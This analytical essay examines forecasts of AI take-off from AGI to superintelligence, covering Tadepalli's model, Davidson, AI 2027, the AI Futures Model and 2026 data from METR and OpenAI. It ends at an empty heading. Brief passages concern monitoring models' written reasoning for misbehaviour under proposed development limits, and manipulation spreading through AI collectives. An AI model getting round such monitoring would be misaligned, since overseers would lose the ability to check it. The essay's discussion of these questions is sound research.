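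Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one task in 10, and later versions make one in 100 and one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time, while the share of tasks done correctly rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If a later version made no mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite, but the share done correctly would be only 100%. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon could still lack abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as creativity.

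He makes a similar point about effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check. In fields without such checks, performance might level off however much compute a system had. An efficiency explosion could then reach its limit without producing a system better than people at everything.

### How the definition decides the answer

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes three forms of superintelligence. They have different implications for running compute:

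| Form | What it can do | Running compute, compared with one AGI on the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | What a person can do, but much faster | 1,000 times as much per second for a 1,000-fold speed-up, but the same total for each task |
| Collective | Large tasks that many smaller minds can divide among themselves | At least in proportion to the number of minds |
| Quality | Intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice | No fixed relation |

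If superintelligence means a large collective of human-level systems, it by definition takes more effective compute than one AGI. How much more depends on the size of the collective. One estimate, based on the comparison with 10,000 experts working for ten years, is 100,000 copies, while Cannell assumed the equivalent of ten billion brains.

Efficiency gains could supply that effective compute without more chips. If efficiency tripled every year, chips that can run 1,000 copies of the first AGI could run 100,000 after about 4.2 years. OpenAI might not have to wait at all, since Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that its present chips could run 20 million researchers, which is 200 times as many as 100,000.

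If superintelligence means a better kind of mind, one that could do things no person can, the definition doesn't determine how much compute it would need. Such a mind might be larger than an AGI, better organised, or both, and only evidence about how such minds work could settle which. AlphaGo Zero needed fewer chips than a weaker predecessor, but it also played better with more search.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that doesn't include a number of experts. An AI system would be superintelligent if a large group of people working with it could do no better than the system alone. They decide against this definition, partly because it might set a much higher bar. People can use AI to extend their own abilities, so an AI system could far exceed unaided experts and still gain from human help.

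The three forms also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who thought and acted ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a collective of a million AGIs might design a single mind of higher quality that ran on one of their chips. The collective's compute would then be designer compute, and the new mind's running compute could be a millionth of it. Predictions that superintelligence will fill data centres and that it will run on one chip could therefore both be right, but about different stages.

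### Collectives of AGIs

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as a separate route from AGI to superintelligence, because running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. The copies might form something like an automated company, in which specialists divide a problem that none of them could solve alone. A manager could plan the work, or a market could coordinate it through prices without a central plan.

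AI collectives would have some advantages over human ones. Large companies need layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive perhaps could. Also, if specialists did the same work with less compute, the collective could use the freed compute to run more members, who could specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, in which Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

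The main doubt is whether copies of one model are different enough to benefit from working together. Human groups gain both from doing tasks at the same time and from combining different skills. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in current AI groups is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it unresolved how much more a group of nearly identical systems could achieve. In such groups, one member's error or manipulation might also spread to all the others.

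Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the contrast between many minds and a better one. They argue that intelligence has always been social and is not a single quantity. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more.

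They also report that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. If that holds generally, one model could have some of the benefits of a group without running as many copies, though a longer debate would still take more compute. The historical argument is less convincing. Human institutions depend on individuals who can read, argue and plan, and chimpanzees have never built such institutions, however large their numbers, so better minds seem to have mattered as well as better organisation.

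An experiment on a real population of AI agents found no benefit from numbers alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They added agents of their own, which looked like ordinary users but posted three kinds of task:

- difficult questions from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam
- problems that required agents to combine information from several contributors
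- very simple exercises in coordination, such as counting in sequence

On the difficult questions, the agents together did far worse than a single leading model. Most posts in the other two groups received no replies. When agents did respond to the problems with scattered information, they often combined it correctly, so Li and colleagues blame a lack of interaction more than a lack of ability.

This is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce a collective intelligence. It is weak evidence about an organised collective, because nobody on MoltBook had assigned the agents roles or given them a reason to cooperate, as a company with two million AI researchers would.

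Human science gives unclear evidence too. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted advances in four lists of important discoveries. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blamed poor organisation, which AI collectives might avoid. Others thought earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, a problem AI collectives would also face. Such lists may also understate recent work, because people can remember only so many famous discoveries.

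### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's growth model partly accounts for the difference between having more workers and having better ones. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If one student can't do some essential part of the work, a thousand students may not be able to either.

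The model therefore divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. People have to do the remaining tasks, and high output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

Suppose AI can do four-fifths of the tasks in a research team and people still do the other fifth. The company has enough chips for the equivalent of 100 AI workers per person. Efficiency then improves tenfold, so the same chips provide 1,000 AI workers per person. To calculate the team's output, let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, X the number of AI workers per person, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's formula for output becomes:

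R = 1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²]

Research output, R, is 1 when people work without AI. With α at 0.8, R is 21.6 before the efficiency gain and 24.6 after. Ten times as many AI workers produce only 14% more research, because people can't keep up with their fifth of the tasks. Even unlimited AI workers could raise R only to 25.

The starting point makes a large difference. The same formula gives these results for other teams, except that the entry for 10 AI workers in the last row uses a simpler rule, because people would also help with the automated tasks:

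| Share of tasks only people can do | 10 AI workers per person | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| A fifth | 9.6 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 25 |
| A tenth | 11.0 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| A hundredth | 11.0 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When people do a fifth of the tasks, going from 10 to 100 AI workers more than doubles output. But with only 10 AI workers per person, making them capable enough to cut the human share of tasks from a tenth to a hundredth barely changes output, because the same few AI workers have to cover more tasks.

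For a software intelligence explosion, both kinds of progress have to be fast enough:

1. Efficiency: λη > β
2. Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

As in the standard model, λ describes how much extra research effort helps, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. When the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because the tasks left to people are then less of a bottleneck.

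Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a rate of return, and the condition holds if that rate is above 1. The efficiency return is the r of earlier models, applied to the compute needed to run AI. The capability return is the corresponding figure for the table's "unlimited" column, which shows the most research a team could do with any number of AI workers.

| Condition | Point estimate of return | 95% range | Simulations in which it holds |
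|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The capability estimate is high because time horizons have grown quickly, doubling every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the research work still left for people. In the example with 1,000 AI workers per person, one doubling would cut the human share from a fifth to about 8% and raise output from 24.6 to about 136. Another tenfold gain in efficiency would instead raise output only to about 25.

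But across the whole research economy, efficiency is the more likely obstacle in the model. The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80% of the simulations. In 37% of the simulations, only capability improves fast enough for an explosion, compared with 7% where only efficiency does.

The capability estimate makes the strong assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing a promising research question may take a person an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If the last tasks left to people are short but hard for AI, AI with longer time horizons would automate less of the work than Tadepalli estimates.

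The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so a company in it never has to wait for chips to train a successor or test an idea.

The model also does not fully solve the problem of the students and Radford. Once AI can do a task at all, the model treats doing it brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately but more efficiently. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would therefore appear only as a gain in efficiency, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such superhuman judgement. METR (2026) identifies a similar gap in a note on the models of Cunningham and colleagues. It is most uncertain about how much an increase in AI capability speeds up progress in algorithms.

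## What take-off forecasts assume about the step from AGI to superintelligence

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A forecast of take-off has to assume how much a more capable AI speeds up research and how far apart AGI and superintelligence are. Forecasters have measured that distance in training compute, years of human research, and differences in skill between people. Whatever unit they use, they estimate the distance mainly by their own judgement.

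### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mainly studied the step that leads up to AGI. It starts with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the later AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the earlier one, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

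He had only rough clues to go on:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extended very far, this gives 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, and training a model ten times larger might take 100 times the compute.
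- If AI could learn a fifth of the tasks from examples lasting seconds but needed examples lasting a month for the rest, the gap would exceed 100,000-fold.

The blog Astral Codex Ten calls these considerations hand-wavy, which is fair.

Developers can cross the gap by spending more on training, buying better chips and improving algorithms. In a simple calculation that assumes no help from AI, a developer facing a 10,000-fold gap first gains a factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Effective compute then grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so the remaining factor of 1,000 takes about 7.5 years. By the same arithmetic, a 100-million-fold gap, which is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, would take 17.5 years, and a 100-fold gap, which is half as large, would take 2.5 years.

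In the full model, AI automates more and more research and economic work during the transition, which takes about 5 years under Davidson's best guesses. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median transition took about 3 years, a tenth took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

Tom Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, but did not estimate how much more compute it would need than AGI. He expected a short gap mainly because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AGIs would increase the labour spent on improving it more than tenfold. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AGI arrives, but the developer can run 100 million AGIs. They would do that much work in about two weeks, though the example allows a month.

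Twelve monthly doublings would make software about 4,000 times more efficient in a year. If getting from AGI to superintelligence takes no more than that gain, the forecast holds even if progress doesn't accelerate. If it takes a gain of about 16 million times, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale, the same pace would take two years. Davidson also expected AI to speed up chip production, and he thought a year would probably be enough even if experiments or long training runs caused delays.

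The framework uses measured data on past spending, chip prices and algorithmic gains. He fitted formulas to this data and found that each doubling of total research spending produced roughly 5 doublings of computing per dollar but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He relied on his own judgement for the size of the gap, the growth of future investment and the strength of bottlenecks.

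### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a take-off that lasts about a year. A supplement to it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long human researchers would take to complete each step toward superintelligence without help from AI and with a fixed supply of chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human research needed for the next step |
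|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the company's best coder, but is faster and cheap to copy | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human AI researcher, but is faster and cheap to copy | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | |

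The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast compresses into about one year. The forecast also rules out any training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. On this view, superintelligence needs no more training compute than AI at roughly human level.

Most of the compression comes from the assumption that the speed-up keeps rising. The last two steps would take 114 years of human research. At a constant speed-up of 25, they would take about 4.6 years. If the speed-up rises from 25 to 2,000 along the way, they take less than six months.

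The 19 years come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that 10 years of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that people would need 5 more to match its best one. Total research effort would then have grown 1.5-fold. They defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, and assumed that each equal gain in skill multiplies total effort by the same factor. The step therefore takes two more 1.5-fold increases:

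15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the guess for matching the best researcher were 10 years instead of 5, each increase would be twofold, and the result would be 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. With the same speed-ups, AI would then take about 11 months over this step instead of 3.6, or about three times as long.

The speed-up estimates are not much firmer. For the superhuman AI researcher, a calculation based on a list of separate effects gave a speed-up of 417, which the forecasters rejected because it felt too high. They preferred two calculations that gave 26 and 24, but both relied on people's opinions about imaginary situations. Both used the survey in which eight researchers guessed how much faster a company with only top employees would progress. The first also used two informal polls, one of 185 people and one of six, about how research speed depends on compute. The second also used a survey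 from an earlier report, which asked five people to imagine having 30 fast copies of each colleague.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not fit the later steps to records of AI research. Their guess of 5 years implies an r of about 4, meaning that research speed doubles four times for each doubling of total effort. Davidson and Houlden later used a median of 1.2 for software. AI 2027 defends the higher value by arguing that efficiency figures miss new abilities. It suggests that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs, so measuring how much study time a program saves would understate its advantage. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that r is about 4.

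The forecast's 80% ranges show how uncertain it is. The range for the last step is 2.4 to a million years of human research, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced these estimates with the *AI Futures Model*, which covers the years before and after full automation in one simulation. It defines superintelligence by skill, as an AI that is twice as far above the best human professional as that person is above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

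The simulation starts with METR's time horizons, which the forecasters extrapolate to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, would need. The time horizons are measured and the trend is fitted to them, but the forecasters have to guess how long a time horizon an automated coder must have.

After that, the result depends mainly on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less as chips for experiments run short. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress can accelerate if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To estimate how quickly taste would improve, the forecasters used how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures, so they had to assume that taste would behave similarly.

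The new model gives a less explosive result than AI 2027, in which each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

The change also affects how much the distance to superintelligence matters. Going from a speed-up of 25 to one of 2,000 takes about six doublings. If the first takes a month, the times are:

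| Each doubling takes | Six doublings | Twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 2.9 months | 3.3 months |
| The same time | 6 months | 12 months |
| 20% more time than the last | 10 months | 40 months |

Doubling the assumed distance from AGI to superintelligence adds less than two weeks with AI 2027's value, but quadruples the time with the new median. People who expect strong acceleration can therefore disagree about what superintelligence is and still agree on when it will arrive, while for everyone else the arrival date depends heavily on the definition.

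Unlike the table, the model includes new chips. In some simulations the intelligence explosion stalls, and superintelligence arrives only once there is more compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model doesn't account for AI designing and making chips, or for the option of switching to research that needs fewer experiments.

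The forecasters also moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using median settings in both models. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Three other changes added about a year each: assuming slower growth in compute and staff, including compute for experiments, and adjusting other settings. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

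### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought many of these details were unnecessary. His alternative, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has only eight parameters, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa assumed that the current growth of compute and algorithmic progress will continue, and he chose conservative assumptions for the rest. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032.

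In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. This happens without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the AI Futures Model's faster scenarios. In those scenarios, superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031. Kwa concludes that existing trends would still produce extremely powerful AI, but later than in those scenarios.

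Kwa does not say how large an efficiency gain superintelligence would require. Most of his simulations would get there by 2035 if a 1,000-fold gain were enough, but many might not if it took a million-fold gain, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. His model is better evidence that AI research could speed up greatly without a sudden jump in ability than it is of when superintelligence will arrive.

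### Checking the forecasts against events

Events up to December 2026 can test only the early part of these forecasts, because people still do some of the research. Davidson's timing already looks too slow. His simulations had a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, but the AI Futures Project found that compute and algorithms had improved faster than he expected and that, with newer data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

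In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

The forecasters' dates have since moved earlier again, closer to those in the original scenario. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than a year earlier, Lifland's median for the automated coder, an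 easier milestone, had been mid-2032.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though they published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. METR's estimate is evidence that AI can speed up research before it replaces researchers, but the AI 2027 scenario also requires the speed-up to reach hundreds of times afterwards.

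Also in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The figure in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too long.

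Naam acknowledges that part of this gap was expected. METR's task lengths describe how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. METR (2026) had also warned that time horizons differ between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

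A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 1.8 years, because closing it takes about five doublings and time horizons double every 131 days in Tadepalli's model. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and he credits the forecasters with saying that benchmark times and real ones might differ a lot.

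Naam's data and the forecasters' latest update could both be right, because they measure different things. An AI that reliably finishes only 16-minute tasks can still speed up research considerably if people give it thousands of them and check the results. It is much further from being able to replace those people, as a superhuman AI researcher would have to.

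## What AI companies' own data showed in 2026

If AI is already helping to build better AI, new models should be improving faster than the growth in compute can explain. Most of the data needed to check this is available only to the companies that build the models. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its records and OpenAI published some of its own figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

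METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

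Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

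The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. A jump worth a year of progress would also double the measured pace over that year, but the pace would then fall back. The unreleased models count against this explanation because they continue the faster trend.

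The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Compute and the newer models

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, meaning that training compute did not start to grow more quickly than before. The newer models may still have taken as much compute as the older ones, or more.

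Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, and better algorithms originally added a threefold gain. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a faster rise in the index implies these yearly gains:

| Pace compared with before | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Gain from algorithms |
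|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 12 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 42 times | 10 times |
| 1.9 | 4 times | 112 times | 28 times |
| 2.8 | 4 times | 1,050 times | 260 times |

In the 1.9 row, each year's model still takes four times as much training compute as the last, but algorithms improve about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The starting figures are typical of the field, not Anthropic's own, and "algorithms" here must include better data and everything else that makes a training run more productive. On these assumptions, software progress had sped up by more than the headline figure of 1.9, because compute's contribution stayed the same.

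METR's finding therefore supports the view that AI can improve faster without faster growth in training compute. It isn't evidence that a company could stop adding compute. Anthropic kept training larger models during the year, and some of the improvements may have worked only because the models were larger.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was causing most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

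Most of the help came from AI models assisting human researchers. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though there were signs that these would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity gains from AI. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. One reason is that staff share chips. Under the two-input formula for research labour and experiments, with equal weights and a σ of 0.83, 12 times the labour would make software progress only 3 times as fast.

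Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that on standard economic assumptions the figure still implied that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive.

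There are other possible explanations for the faster progress:

- Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors. Naam attributes much of the acceleration in its public record to this, and copying a known advance is usually easier than making one.
- Spending and other inputs also grew faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found, by Naam's account, that this appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they could not say how much of the gain came from AI.
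- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which METR itself raised as a possibility. Any normal year would then look fast by comparison.
- A new technique can raise the pace without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures at about the time that reasoning models appeared.

The arrival of reasoning models can't easily explain Anthropic's later acceleration, since the company released its first one in early 2025, within METR's comparison period. Higher spending is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

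METR warned that the index might also exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so the models could have improved less at work that nobody can score automatically.

### Missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers when a conclusion depended on something they could not see. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

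METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 1.9 figure is the firmer of the two main results because it comes from benchmark scores. Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public version. This is unfortunate because the case for a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on whether a shortage of experiments would slow progress.

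### OpenAI's perplexity data

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in a scaling law. Researchers calculate it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then reversing the sign. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

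OpenAI measured its models before post-training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The last two numerical columns in the table can be calculated from the first if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
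| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| Next range to watch | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences in value look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. The link between the values and the abilities may also be partly coincidental because, as Mowshowitz points out, many things about the models were improving at the same time.

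Most of the fall since GPT-4 happened in 2026, and Pachocki notes a steep acceleration that year. With compute growing at its usual rate, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

The acceleration is partly due to the slow start. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and longer reasoning. If the company then returned to improving pre-training, loss would have started to fall quickly again even without help from AI.

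In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. This may still be compatible with METR's 80% for Anthropic, because METR counted AI that assists researchers, whereas Pachocki may have meant only work that AI did in their place. Anthropic's index also includes gains from post-training, which OpenAI's loss figures leave out.

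It is also hard to work out from the loss figures how much more compute the newer models needed, because OpenAI does not know the loss floor for this code. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's scaling law, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, about 19 times as much if it were 0.5, and about 270 times as much if it were 0.65. Hoffmann's exponent comes from ordinary text, so the figures for code might differ. The increase in effective compute could also have come from more chips or from better algorithms, and OpenAI's essay doesn't say how much came from each.

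### A possible measurement artefact

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A change in how the models divide text into tokens could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new system with GPT-4o. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old system and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new system divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of about 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have made the flat period look flatter by hiding some real progress after GPT-4. It would not explain a fall among later models that all use the new system.

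A model could also score higher on this test by training on more code that resembles OpenAI's, without becoming better in general. Scores on several kinds of text would show whether that had happened.

### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose a way of limiting AI development. Developers would agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and would not train models beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI better. They would have to define the required improvement in advance, for example a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching that goal, they would set the next limit.

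A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute. A developer capped at 10^27 FLOP could keep building better models by improving its algorithms, whereas the same improvements would make it reach a cap on loss sooner. Mowshowitz reports a similar point from a METR employee, who said, speaking personally, that much of the acceleration seemed to come from gains in efficiency.

Developers use different tokens and test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies to make the same comparison, OpenAI would have to give them the same access, or the industry would have to agree on a common test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also asks whether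 rivals and developers of open models would accept such a limit.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure improvements made after pre-training, as Pachocki acknowledges. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2. A company that reached the cap could keep improving its models through longer reasoning, better tools and training on particular skills, and some of those gains might help it do AI research.

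### Research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Data on individual research tasks are less dramatic. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished internal tasks with and without human help, and it updated them in November. According to Naam, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

An 86% success rate is useful to a researcher who can check each result, but it is low for a system working alone. If a project required 20 such tasks in a row, each with an independent 86% chance of success, an AI would complete them all only about 5% of the time (0.86^20). The true figure could be higher because agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but many research projects involve far more than 20 steps.

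Naam also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completes none autonomously. This fits METR's finding that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. It also means the companies had not yet tested a loop in which AI designs its successor alone. The acceleration in 2026 came from people and AI together, so we can't infer from it how fast AI would progress without people.

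### The NanoGPT study

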